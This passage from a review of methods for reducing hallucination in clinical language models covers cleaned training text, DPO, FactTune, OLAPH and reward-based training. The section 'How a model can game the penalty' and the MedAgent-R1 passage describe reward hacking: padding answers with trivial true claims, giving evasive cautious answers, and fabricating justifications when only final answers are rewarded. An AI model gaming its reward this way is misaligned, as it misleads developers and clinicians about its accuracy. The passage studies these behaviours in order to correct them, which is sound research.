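Both versions of Llama 2 were tuned, so the experiment compares two kinds of training text and can't show whether tuning helped. The GPT-4 results offer a hint. GPT-4 averaged 0.45 hallucinations with no examples in the prompt, about the same (0.40) with five cleaned examples, and more (0.70) with five original ones. That would fit the idea that uncleaned text adds hallucinations and cleaning only prevents this. But these averages come from only 9, 8 and 14 hallucinations, and GPT-4 is a poor substitute for an untuned Llama 2.

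Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, made the missing comparison by testing a newer open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, before and after supervised fine-tuning on doctor-written summaries. They used the same task and labeling protocol, and clinicians marked the errors without knowing which version had written each summary. The model produced 29 hallucinations before fine-tuning and 57 after.

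Most of the increase was in procedures and the categories that cleaning had improved in Llama 2. Unsupported conditions rose from 8 to 15, procedures from 2 to 11 and medications from 1 to 8. Tuning also lowered the clinicians' rating for consistency with the source from 4.08 to 3.03 out of 5, but raised their rating for fluency from 4.05 to 4.53.

Seethakantha and colleagues didn't tune a version on cleaned summaries. If cleaning reduced the 57 hallucinations by the same 40% as in Llama 2, about 34 would remain, still more than the 29 without tuning. This is a rough illustration, since the 40% figure is uncertain and comes from a different model. Nobody appears to have published human counts for a current open-weight model in all three versions (untuned, tuned on original text and tuned on cleaned text), so the 2024 experiment hasn't been properly replicated.

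### Rewriting the training text automatically

Cleaning by hand is slow. The students needed 36 hours each just to mark the 100 doctor-written summaries and agree on the marks. Adams, Shing and colleagues had already automated the cleaning of a much larger set of hospital-course summaries in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022), using all the earlier notes from each stay as the source.

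Their software first matched each sentence in a doctor's summary with up to five sentences from the notes. It counted the sentence as supported if every medical term in it had a match in the notes and its BERTScore precision was at least 0.75. By this test, 59% of the sentences were unsupported. The notes surely did support some of these, because the software also rejected sentences that reported a documented fact in very different words.

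Adams's later thesis, *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024), explains that almost every summary had some unsupported content, so the simplest remedy, dropping those summaries, would leave little to train on. Adams and colleagues therefore trained a small model to rewrite unsupported sentences.

No examples of such rewriting existed, so the researchers made their own. They took sentences that the notes supported, corrupted them by swapping medical terms and deleting phrases, and trained the model to restore the originals using the notes. They then ran it on the 595,300 unsupported sentences, generated ten candidates for each, and kept the best-scoring one. In one case, the doctor had written that a coughing patient received Robitussin and codeine, neither of which was in the notes. The rewritten sentence kept the cough, dropped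 both drugs, and added the breathing support that was in the notes.

They trained the same summarization model, Longformer, on each version of the text:

| Training text | Medical terms not found in the notes | Supported terms from the doctor's summary that the model included |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8% | 48.2% |
| Original, ignoring the loss on unsupported terms | 33.8% | 47.7% |
| Filtered, poorly supported summaries removed | 18.4% | 46.9% |
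| Rewritten, staying close to the notes' wording | 3.8% | 54.0% |
| Rewritten, with freer wording | 5.6% | 57.1% |

Filtering halved the share of unsupported terms but slightly lowered coverage. Rewriting improved both by a wide margin. Ignoring the unsupported terms during training helped little, perhaps because the model still learned the sentences around them and so had to name some drug after a phrase like "the patient was given".

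The size of the improvement is partly due to the method, because much the same term matching was used to select sentences for rewriting and to score the output. The score also rose, from 48.4% to 83.7%, on a separate check in which another model judged whether the notes implied each sentence. The only human evaluation came from one clinician, who took four full days to rate three summaries for each of ten patients. Consistency rose from 1.5 out of 5 with original training text to 3.2 with filtered text and 3.5 with rewritten text. Coherence fell from 3.5 to 2.7 with rewriting, which handled each sentence separately and could break the flow of a summary.

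Longformer was also a weak model by today's standards. After training on the original text, it produced one summary in which four of the six sentences were made up. Current models have far less room to improve, so cleaning their training text is unlikely to reduce hallucination tenfold.

### Newer filters

*Actionable Feedback* (2026) comes closest to a modern test. It tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on hospital-course summaries containing simulated user edits, some of which added facts that the record didn't support. An automatic classifier flagged these edits, and the software reversed 0%, 30%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the flagged edits before training. All three measures of groundedness improved with each increase in the percentage reversed.

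This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the results changed with the amount of unsupported text, which was the only thing that varied. It also suggests that an imperfect filter is still worth using. The main weakness is that the edits were simulated. Real additions by doctors may be harder to detect, and GPT-4 found only about a fifth of those the medical students had marked.

In a radiology experiment, by contrast, further tuning on cleaned text did little to reduce hallucination. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) started with a model that had already learned to write chest X-ray reports from uncleaned text (*Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*). They used GPT-4 to remove references to earlier exams from 19,806 training reports, then tuned the model further on the result. Lines that mentioned an earlier exam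 barely fell, from 1.34 to 1.28 per report, and the share of reports with at least one such line rose from 52% to 56%. Preference tuning with the same cleaned reports did reduce these mentions.

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone can't remove this kind of hallucination, but their experiment can't show that. GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the references, and the researchers had picked reports that were likely to contain comparisons, so the cleaned set may have had nearly as many references as ordinary reports do.

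The order of training may matter too. The X-ray model had learned to invent comparisons before it was trained on any cleaned reports. Adams and colleagues saw a similar failure with a method that trains on everything first and later skips the examples with the highest loss. The method left the share of unsupported terms at 36.3%, and they suspect that the model never unlearned what it learned in the first phase. A hospital would therefore do better to clean its text before any tuning than to add clean examples afterward.

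Developers can also train on the bad passages instead of discarding them. For general summarization, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, trained models on hallucination-free summaries and marked unfaithful passages. Of their three methods, unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of the marked words, worked best. It goes further than ignoring the loss on marked words, which helped little in Adams and colleagues' work, but it still requires a person or an automated system to mark the errors.

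If developers clean only the training set and then use ROUGE to choose which saved version of the model to keep, they may favor one that repeats doctors' unsupported additions, because ROUGE rewards that repetition. Dua and colleagues found that ROUGE-L scores for Llama-3.3-70B's summaries correlated much more strongly with agreement with the doctor on unsupported facts (0.49) than on supported ones (0.10).

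### Supplying what the doctor knew

Instead of deleting a statement from the training text, developers can add its source to the model's input. *VividMed* (2024), which presents a model for medical images, used Llama 3 70B to remove references to outside information from the training reports, but only because most public datasets lack the earlier scans and patient histories behind those references. A hospital that tunes a model on its own archive often has these records and can include them in the input, so that true and useful statements stay in the training text.

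This won't work for decisions that the doctor makes at discharge and first writes down in the summary. A model tuned on properly cleaned text should leave these decisions out, so the doctor has to add a new metformin dose, for example, to the draft by hand.

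## Can a model be trained to prefer its more accurate answers?

Developers can train a model to prefer its more accurate answers, and automatic checkers then find fewer false or unsupported claims in its output. But most studies test the model with the same kind of checker that guided its training, and few have had clinicians count the errors. Recent work has moved from training on fixed pairs of answers to reinforcement learning.

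### Learning from the model's own answers

SFT on other people's answers can teach a model to invent facts. Preference tuning can avoid this by using pairs of answers the model wrote itself. Suppose a model answers a question about metformin six times and gives the right maximum dose twice. If a checker identifies the two correct answers, training can make the model more likely to give that dose. The training text contains no new fact, because the model could already produce the right dose.

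Ranking answers by accuracy also ignores their wording, whereas the SFT loss penalizes correct paraphrases of the reference answer. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* that a model can reduce that loss by spreading its probability over many possible answers, some of them false.

If none of the six answers gives the right dose, however, the model cannot learn it from any pair of them, and the checker can only favor an answer that leaves the dose out. The source of the answers also matters. When Lin and colleagues trained a model to prefer biographies written with retrieved text over ones written from memory, its wrong claims rose by more than half.

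### Direct preference optimization

The most common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). Its loss for one pair of answers is:

L = −log σ( β log [P(y₊ | x) / P₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [P(y₋ | x) / P₀(y₋ | x)] )

Here x is the question, y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ is the rejected one. P is the probability of an answer under the model in training, and P₀ is its probability under a frozen copy from before DPO. Each ratio measures how much more or less likely an answer has become. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as the preferred answer's ratio rises relative to the rejected answer's.

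A larger value of the constant β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy, because the loss levels off after a smaller change. Earlier methods trained a separate model to score answers, then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores. DPO skips the separate model by treating β times an answer's log ratio as its score.

Suppose a patient asks for the maximum daily dose of metformin. The preferred answer is "2,550 mg" and the rejected one is "5,000 mg". With β at 0.1, the loss changes as follows:

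| | Before training | Right answer gains | Both answers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "2,550 mg" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Probability of "5,000 mg" | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Log ratio for "2,550 mg" | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Log ratio for "5,000 mg" | 0 | −2.30 | −3.00 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

In the last column, the loss falls even though the right answer has become less likely, because the wrong answer's probability has dropped even more. The remaining probability goes to other answers, which may be vague or contain a different error. A falling DPO loss therefore doesn't prove that a model has become more accurate.

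DPO compares whole answers, which in practice are usually at least a paragraph long. If the preferred answer has eight true claims and two false ones, training favors all ten. The method relies on false claims appearing more often in rejected answers than in preferred ones across thousands of pairs.

### FactTune

Tian and colleagues built these pairs automatically, in a method called FactTune:

1. Sample several answers to each question, with enough randomness that they differ.
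2. Split each answer into atomic claims and calculate its FActScore against Wikipedia.
3. Pair up the answers to each question, prefer the one with the higher score, and discard ties.
4. Train the model on the answers with SFT, then on the pairs with DPO.

For the medical part of the study, GPT-3.5 wrote six questions about each of 200 common conditions, such as what the usual symptoms of a stroke are. Tian and colleagues used 150 conditions for training and 50 for testing. Six answers to a question make 15 pairs, so the 900 training questions could supply up to 13,500. The results for the 7-billion-parameter (7B) versions of Llama 2 were:

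| Version | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, SFT only | 11.75 | 6.75 | 63.5% |
| Llama 2, FactTune with Wikipedia | 12.53 | 3.47 | 78.3% |
| Llama 2, FactTune with model confidence | 11.41 | 4.80 | 70.4% |
| Llama-2-chat, Meta's own tuned version | 9.63 | 5.50 | 63.6% |
| Llama-2-chat, then FactTune with Wikipedia | 9.38 | 5.25 | 68.2% |

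Tian and colleagues report that FactTune with Wikipedia reduced the share of wrong claims by 40%, from 36.4% for Llama-2-chat to 21.7%. The number of correct claims rose, so the model didn't simply say less. But claim counts don't measure whether the claims became vaguer, since "the dose depends on kidney function" and "the maximum is 2,550 mg a day" each count as one correct claim.

A hospital would more likely start from a chat model, where FactTune achieved much less. Wrong claims fell only from 5.50 to 5.25 per answer. The published share of correct claims is 68.2%, but the paper's counts give 64.1%, almost the same as before tuning. The improvement may have been small partly because the answers in the medical training set came from Llama 1 rather than the chat model itself.

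The test was also small. Nearly all the averages are multiples of 1/32, which suggests each comes from 32 answers, although 50 conditions with six questions each would allow 300.

Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to build the pairs and to grade the results, so they also paid online workers to check a sample of Llama 1's answers against Wikipedia. The workers rated 66% of claims as correct after SFT and 84% after FactTune. This is good evidence that the model didn't merely exploit faults in FActScore. However, the workers weren't medically trained, and the sample was favorable, with a FActScore gain of 27 points compared with 8 in the main test.

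#### Using the model's confidence

FactTune can also work without a reference. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What is the usual starting dose of metformin?", and a model answers it 20 times. If 14 answers agree, the claim scores 0.7. This relies on consistent answers being more likely to be correct.

The method needs few resources, but it has an obvious weakness in medicine, because a model that always gives the same wrong dose gets a perfect score. In the test, it cut wrong claims by 29% in Llama 2 but increased them from 6.31 to 6.88 per answer in Llama 1.

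### Repeating the process with OLAPH

In *OLAPH*, Jeong and colleagues applied DPO repeatedly to five 7B models, including three already tuned for medicine. They first used SFT to train each model on the best of its own answers. In every later round, the model wrote six answers to each question, and they used DPO to train it on pairs drawn from a ranking of those answers. The ranking score added together three ROUGE scores, two measures of similarity in meaning, and the *K-QA* comprehensiveness score minus the *K-QA* hallucination score.

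The researchers used five sets of health questions and tested each model on a set they had left out of its training. On the *K-QA* questions that doctors had answered, the first round changed the scores as follows:

| Model | Reference statements contradicted | Must-have statements included |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.9% → 35.9% | 51.7% → 64.4% |
| Mistral | 42.4% → 23.7% | 58.2% → 74.1% |
| Meditron | 56.9% → 28.8% | 46.1% → 71.4% |
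| Self-BioRAG | 34.9% → 29.9% | 68.2% → 72.2% |
| BioMistral | 64.6% → 27.3% | 38.6% → 78.4% |

The measure behind these apparently large reductions in hallucination seems faulty. A statement that an answer doesn't mention should count as neither included nor contradicted, so the two percentages should normally add up to well under 100. They add up to between 97 and 108 in all 50 results that Jeong and colleagues report. The small classifier that judged the answers probably marked missing statements as contradicted. The best system in the original *K-QA* study, which used a different judge, contradicted only about 2%. The reported drop in hallucination may therefore be mostly a drop in omissions.

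For later rounds, Jeong and colleagues report only comprehensiveness minus hallucination. They also repeated the training without this difference in the ranking score, leaving only the similarity measures. BioMistral's results were:

| Stage | Full ranking score | Similarity measures only |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −26.0 | −26.0 |
| After SFT | 38.2 | 33.5 |
| After first round of DPO | 81.2 | 33.3 |
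| After second round of DPO | 86.5 | 33.3 |

DPO improved the checked statements only when the ranking included them, so training a model to imitate good answers wasn't enough. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the previous table lists a score of 51.1 after the first round, not 81.2.

Much of the early gain came from the models learning to answer at all. Before training, Self-BioRAG answered a question about bulging eyes with only a page reference to a textbook. Later high scores didn't guarantee good answers. After two rounds, Mistral scored a perfect 100 on a question about taking Zyrtec with hydroxyzine, although its answer left out whether the two are safe together. BioMistral scored 88.9 for an answer that the antidepressant Lexapro raises "the level of shrill in the brain".

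FActScore is a more independent test because it played no part in the training. Jeong and colleagues used it to check claims against Wikipedia and medical sources such as research abstracts, guidelines and textbooks. Scores fell after SFT but rose well above the starting level after repeated DPO, which is some evidence that accuracy improved.

The reference answers limit what a model can learn from this method. GPT-4 wrote them for 3,981 of 4,948 questions, about 80%. Three doctors preferred GPT-4's answers to those of the *K-QA* doctors on criteria such as reasoning and omissions, so GPT-4's answers were probably good on the whole. But where GPT-4 was wrong, the training would favor answers that repeat its mistake.

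### Removing one kind of invention from X-ray reports

DPO is easier to apply when developers want to remove one well-defined error. Banerjee and colleagues used it on a model whose chest X-ray reports made comparisons with earlier exams it had not been given. In each training pair, the rejected report was a radiologist's original, and the preferred one was GPT-4's edit with the comparisons removed. For instance, "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". The model had written neither report, but the two differed only in the lines the researchers wanted to change.

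Ordinary DPO also penalizes the correct lines in a rejected report. Banerjee and colleagues therefore tried giving the unchanged lines half weight or none. They counted comparisons with a keyword search, and a radiologist or a radiology trainee reviewed 33 cases without knowing which model had written each report:

| Training | Lines mentioning an earlier exam, per report | Reports with any such line | Reports with a major error, out of 33 |
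|---|---|---|---|
| Before further tuning | 1.34 | 52% | 21 |
| SFT on edited reports | 1.28 | 56% | 20 |
| DPO, all lines equal | 0.42 | 27% | 21 |
| DPO, unchanged lines at half weight | 0.28 | 21% | 28 |
| DPO, changed lines only | 0.39 | 25% | 23 |

According to the keyword search, all three versions of DPO removed most of the comparisons. The experts' counts fell less sharply, from 0.97 lines per report to between 0.30 and 0.52. The keyword search matched the experts' count in 135 of 165 reports and tended to overcount in the rest.

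The DPO versions were trained against one kind of invention, and none of them reduced major errors. The version that removed the most comparisons had the most major errors. With 33 cases, the increase from 21 to 28 could be partly chance, but that version also scored lower on an automatic measure of clinical accuracy.

### Do the gains carry over to other questions?

A model tuned on one kind of question may become less accurate on others. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, tuned two chat models on about 2,750 pairs of biographies each, ranked by FActScore. They then tested the models on new biographies and three other tasks. One used questions with a false premise, such as why Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (he won the 1921 prize). The scores before and after DPO were:

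| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | 82.1 → 87.4 | 86.4 → 91.9 |
| Open-ended questions (FActScore) | 60.4 → 62.4 | 69.1 → 72.3 |
| False-premise questions (accuracy) | 23.0 → 36.2 | 82.9 → 56.0 |
| Short factual questions (accuracy) | 68.1 → 65.1 | 74.3 → 70.2 |

The gains on open-ended questions were small, and Llama 3's score for spotting false premises fell by 27 points, which is too large a drop to be chance on a test of 986 questions. Yuan and colleagues also tried four other preference methods. Accuracy on short factual questions fell with all five methods in both models, while results on false premises varied. Adding more biography pairs made Llama 2 even less accurate on the short questions.

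Yuan and colleagues argue that the tuning was too superficial to change how the models answer other kinds of question. When they compared Llama 2 before and after tuning, less than a third as many word choices had changed on open-ended questions as on biographies. Superficial tuning could explain a small gain, but not Llama 3's large drop on questions with false premises, where the tuning clearly changed its answers.

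To fix this, they added about 2,000 pairs in which the model judges a single fact true or false. With DPO, the added pairs raised Llama 3's accuracy on short questions to 77.3%, above its starting level. Accuracy on false premises recovered only to 67.3%.

The study didn't include medical questions, but patients' questions often rest on a false assumption, such as that a drug is safe because it is herbal. A hospital that tunes a model on ordinary questions about common conditions would also need to test it on questions that contain false assumptions.

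### Reinforcement learning on clinical notes

DPO usually learns from pairs of answers collected before training, and these pairs can become outdated as the model changes. Reinforcement learning avoids this because a checker scores new answers throughout training. Developers choose how answers are scored, so they can reward completeness as well as accuracy.

*Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Oracle Health, which sells electronic record systems, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write notes from doctor-patient conversations. GPT-4o first listed the claims in each conversation. During training, Llama wrote three notes per conversation, and GPT-4o measured each note's precision (the share of its claims that the conversation supports) and recall (the share of the conversation's claims that it includes).

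The reward was ten times the F1 score. A method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then adjusted the model to increase:

(1/k) × Σⱼ log P(noteⱼ | conversation) × (rⱼ − r̄)

Here k is the number of notes, rⱼ is the reward for one note and r̄ is the average reward for the group. If the three notes receive rewards of 7.0, 7.5 and 8.0, training makes the third more likely and the first less likely, and the second has no direct effect. No doctor has to write an example note, so the model doesn't learn to imitate details that only the doctor knew.

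Including recall in the reward prevents the model from scoring high with a nearly blank note, but it can also favor a note with a larger share of unsupported claims. A note with 90% precision and 60% recall earns 7.2, while one with 85% precision and 70% recall earns 7.7 because it includes more of the conversation.

In practice, both measures improved:

| Test conversations | Version | Precision | Recall |
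|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training data | Before training | 84.4% | 64.6% |
| Same collection as the training data | After GRPO | 89.9% | 69.2% |
| ACI-Bench, a separate collection | Before training | 88.6% | 65.2% |
| ACI-Bench, a separate collection | After GRPO | 90.8% | 69.7% |

Unsupported claims fell from 15.6% to 10.1% on the first set and from 11.4% to 9.2% on the second, ACI-Bench. This evidence is stronger than that in most of the earlier studies because the comparison is with the same model before this training, and omissions fell too. The smaller reduction on ACI-Bench is the better guide to what a hospital could expect, since the hospital's conversations will also differ from the training set.

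The main weakness is that these results come from the same scoring method used for training. As a check, Jhaveri and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare the ACI-Bench notes from before and after training. It found fewer hallucinations and omissions in the later notes, but chose each set as more factual about equally often. The study's abstract, however, reports a preference for the trained model's factuality. A blind count of hallucinations and omissions by clinicians would help settle the question.

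### Reinforcement learning on medical answers

Rewarding only correct final answers can increase hallucination. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a 7B model that searches for evidence before answering medical questions. When training rewarded only the right answer, regardless of whether the evidence supported it, the rate of fabricated justifications rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. Requiring the justification to match the evidence as well cut the rate to 4.7% with no loss of accuracy. The checker used to measure these rates can miss subtler faults, such as a missing warning.

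The largest experiment of this kind is in *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a 235-billion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Baichuan. An earlier version learned mainly from rubrics, which are lists of points that a good answer should cover. Once it covered the common points, it began adding rarer clinical details, which could earn a little more reward but were more likely to be wrong.

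Dou and colleagues therefore added a fact checker to training. One model splits each answer into claims. Another searches guidelines and other medical sources, then labels each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain. A single training step can produce thousands of claims, so the software stores verdicts and reuses them for claims with the same meaning. This avoids about 85% of the searches.

#### How a model can game the penalty

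The simplest reward subtracts a penalty for the share of claims that are false. Dou and colleagues identify two ways a model can lower that share without correcting its errors. It can add true but trivial claims. If two of an answer's ten claims are false, adding ten such claims lowers the error rate from 20% to 10%. It can also give short, cautious answers that leave out useful information.

To discourage padding, their software groups claims that mean the same thing and gives more weight to those closest to the answer's main content. To discourage excessive caution, it applies the full penalty only to answers that already do well on the rubric:

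R = R(task) + λ × R(fact)

R(task) is the rubric score from 0 to 1. R(fact) is minus the weighted share of refuted or uncertain claims, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the rubric score. λ is only 0.007 at a rubric score of 0.75, 0.5 at 0.85, and 0.993 at 0.95. The drawback is that an answer with a poor rubric score receives almost no penalty for false claims.

#### Results

Dou and colleagues compared versions of the model trained with and without the fact checker on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics for grading the answers. With the fact checker, the share of refuted claims fell from 4.68% to 2.45%, and the share of uncertain claims from 3.64% to 2.07%. The HealthBench score dropped slightly, from 66.2 to 65.1.

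A separate experiment compared three rewards from the same starting point. With the rubric alone, the hallucination rate rose to about 8% during training. The simple penalty lowered the rate but also sharply reduced the rubric score. The adjusted penalty lowered the rate to about 3.5% and preserved most of the rubric score. This is good evidence that the details of the reward matter and that training on a rubric alone can make a model less accurate.

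These are the best results so far for reducing false claims in medical answers by training, because they come from a large recent model and include a measure of usefulness. Their main limitation is that the final test used an improved version of the checker from training, which used GPT-5 to extract the claims and ran new searches for each one. The results are also given as shares of all claims, without the number of claims per answer, so padding answers with extra true claims could explain part of the improvement.

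Dou and colleagues also tested the model's knowledge separately. Of the refuted claims that remained after training, 44.9% agreed with that knowledge, a higher share than before. The researchers conclude that training taught the model to keep to its existing knowledge without adding to it, which fits the reasoning behind preference tuning. They go too far in describing the remaining errors as mostly honest mistakes, since fewer than half fully agreed with the model's knowledge.

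### Errors that the checker misses

Training doesn't penalize the kinds of error that the checker misses, and a test with the same checker won't reveal them. Drug doses are a particular risk in Baichuan's system because, as Dou and colleagues acknowledge, its store of earlier verdicts can treat two claims as equivalent when they differ slightly in dose. The system could then give a wrong dose the verdict for the right one. They say their grouping and weighting of claims deals with this, but give no separate results for doses. The small model that extracts claims during training also finds only about 73% of the claims that GPT-5 finds, so some false statements never reach the checker.

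Some rewards measure qualities other than accuracy. *Hallucination Mitigating for Medical Report Generation* (2026) combines a check of 14 findings in chest X-ray reports with a GPT-3.5 score for how coherent and plausible each sentence is. The GPT-3.5 score gives little protection against invented findings, because they can be plausible too. *Beyond N-grams* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) instead compares medical terms and the overall diagnosis, which is closer to what a radiologist would check.

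Like FActScore, most rewards count every error equally. *ASCRIBE* (2026), a system for writing Thai clinical notes, uses precision and completeness rewards based on those of Jhaveri and colleagues and adds a reward for clinical significance.

If the reward comes from the kind of overly literal judge that *Beyond Literal Summarization* criticizes, the model could learn to leave out a reasonable working diagnosis. This would lower the measured hallucination rate but make the note less useful to the next doctor.

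## What happened when tuned models were tested on clinical tasks?

In recent clinical tests, tuned models usually wrote text that was closer to doctors' own, and doctors tended to rate it higher. Most of these studies didn't count hallucinations, so they can't show whether the models invented fewer facts. Hallucinations fell sharply in one narrow task, finding listed facts in a note. In free text, clinicians doing a blind count found that supervised fine-tuning had nearly doubled hallucinations.

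### Discharge instructions for patients

In *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, researchers in Saudi Arabia tuned Mistral NeMo, an open-weight model with 12 billion parameters, to write the instructions that patients take home. They separated the doctor's instructions from the rest of the text in 35,851 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, using the instructions as the target output and the remaining text as the input. They trained on 28,673 of these pairs and tested on 3,621.

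They tuned the model twice with QLoRA on the same pairs. One version had a 21-word prompt that only named the task. The other had a 587-word prompt that described what to include, such as medication changes and warning signs. Each version received its own prompt again in the test:

| Measure | Short prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 78.9 | 87.1 |
| ROUGE-1 | 16.6 | 42.7 |
| ROUGE-2 | 2.0 | 45.8 |
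| ROUGE-L | 8.6 | 26.5 |
| Outputs that physicians rated unsafe | 34 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

The researchers credit the detailed instructions for the difference. They didn't test Mistral NeMo without tuning, so the results can't show what effect tuning itself had.

The version with the short prompt also seems to have gone wrong for some other reason. The researchers gave five untuned models a basic prompt on 200 cases, and all five scored higher than this version on BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and BERTScore. A detailed prompt raised the untuned models' BERTScore by at most 1.2 points, while the tuned versions differed by 8.1 points. Training on 28,673 examples shouldn't leave a model further from doctors' instructions than no training, unless there was a fault such as a wrong chat template. Every output from this version also contained "###" heading marks, which never appear in the doctors' text.

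The reported ROUGE-2 score is three points higher than ROUGE-1, which can't be right for texts of this length because a matching pair of neighboring words always contains matching single words. The study includes no explanation for this. Its BLEU-4 results are also inconsistent, with a rise of 20 points overall but less than one point in each of the six groups of hospital services that make up the test set.

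The researchers didn't count hallucinations because they found such errors too hard to label reliably, so they present a few selected cases instead. In one, the patient had vertigo. The short-prompt version falsely stated that the patient had language problems, hallucinations and a heart condition. The detailed version described the dizziness correctly but added that doctors had started Valium, which the doctor's instructions don't mention. The researchers call this a hallucination, but they compared the output with the doctor's instructions, not the record, so the patient may have received Valium.

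Two consultants rated safety, each judging 20 cases in their own field. An output had to include explicit warning signs to count as safe, so the ratings partly measure omissions. Nobody told the consultants which version had written each text, but the heading marks made the versions easy to tell apart. The detailed version's results are more informative than the comparison between versions. The consultants judged 16 of its 40 outputs safe as written, 22 in need of minor changes and 2 unsafe.

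### Discharge notes at a Swiss hospital

A test at the Cantonal Hospital Aarau included both tuned and untuned versions of the same model. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026) used QLoRA to tune Mixtral 8x7B, an older open-weight model from Mistral, on German-language notes. They tuned a separate version for each of three reasons for admission: planned chemotherapy (1,028 training notes), acute coronary syndrome (1,920), which includes heart attacks, and acute low back pain (1,494).

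Each of five set-ups then wrote notes for the same 30 patients. Nine physicians rated all 150 notes without knowing which model had written them. They scored nine qualities from 1 to 5, for a total between 9 and 45:

| Set-up | Median rating | ROUGE-L, simple cases | ROUGE-L, complex cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B, instructions only | 28 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, four example notes in the prompt | 32 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
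| Mixtral 8x7B, tuned | 33 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, four example notes in the prompt | 30 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Llama 3.1 70B, the fifth set-up, had a similar median to Mixtral 8x22B. Tuning raised the small model's rating by five points over instructions alone, but including four example notes in the prompt raised it by four points. By comparison, simple cases scored three points higher than complex ones across all set-ups.

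The physicians also often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When two of them compared the same pair of models, they preferred the same one 62 to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices.

The tuned model did better than the other Mixtral set-ups on "free of hallucinations", one of the nine qualities, and Burn and colleagues take this as a sign that tuning reduces hallucination. But they acknowledge that they didn't quantify these errors beyond the ratings. A score from 1 to 5 doesn't measure how many statements a model invented. Physicians who like the way a note reads may also judge its content more kindly, and the tuned model's largest advantages were in organization and natural tone.

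There was also reason to expect the model to invent details. The doctors who wrote the training notes had the whole record, but the model received only the admission and discharge dates, the history of the present illness, and the diagnoses and procedures. Only a count of unsupported statements would show whether the model learned to add details missing from its input.

Four other physicians tried to tell the tuned model's notes from those written by doctors. They were right 51.7% of the time, no better than chance, and labeled 35% of the model's notes and 32% of the doctors' notes as machine-written. The model had clearly learned the doctors' style, which makes checking harder because readers couldn't spot an invented statement from its wording.

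### Notes from conversations

Ahmed and Sadeque (2026), in *Clinical Note Generation From Doctor-Patient Conversations*, tuned four small models on MTS-Dialog, a public set of 1,700 short, simulated conversations paired with notes. They used 1,201 pairs for training and 400 for testing. One physician rated a sample of the output from 1 to 5:

| Tuned model | ROUGE-1 | Medical accuracy | Completeness |
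|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.457 | 4.66 | 4.65 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.456 | 4.43 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.389 | 4.55 | 4.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.369 | 4.29 | 4.38 |

Meditron had extra pretraining on medical text, but the physician rated it less accurate than two general models. The differences are small, given that only one person rated the models. The study did not compare the models with untuned versions or count hallucinations.

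Ahmed and Sadeque report that when a conversation didn't reveal the patient's sex, all four models mostly wrote that the patient was male. They suspect a bias from pretraining. The training notes could also be responsible, because they sometimes state a sex that the conversation doesn't reveal, which trains the models to guess.

Prompting the models to identify the patient's gender from the context did not significantly improve the results. The new prompt still required an answer when the conversation didn't indicate the patient's gender. Ahmed and Sadeque propose correcting the notes and adding the patient's sex to the conversations, so that the models have a source for it.

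Two settings may have increased errors. The software cut off text beyond 512 tokens, so for the longest conversations a note could include details missing from the model's input. The models also chose words with some randomness, which sometimes leads to a less probable word. Burn and colleagues turned this randomness off, which is safer for copying facts.

Ahmed and Sadeque tripled the training set by translating it into French and Spanish and back into English, but Llama-3-8B's ROUGE-1 score fell from 0.457 to 0.413.

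In *A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation*, a Llama 2 model further pretrained on text from the field did worse than the original chat model at turning therapists' rough notes into formal ones. Its notes were too short, missed important details and often misrepresented the rough notes. The chat model also made such errors, but its notes were closer to the source. The researchers based these findings on reading the output rather than counting errors.

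### Treatment advice and medical questions

Treatment advice combines the two tasks of writing from a record and answering from memory. The model receives facts about a patient but has to recommend drugs and tests that the record doesn't contain. He, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models*, tuned three models with LoRA on outpatient records from West China Hospital in Chengdu. The full dataset covered 20,619 patients. Five endocrinologists rated the recommendations from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had made them:

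| Model | Medication accuracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 2.96 → 4.48 | 3.60 → 4.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.80 → 4.68 | 2.86 → 4.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.98 → 4.26 | 3.14 → 3.80 |

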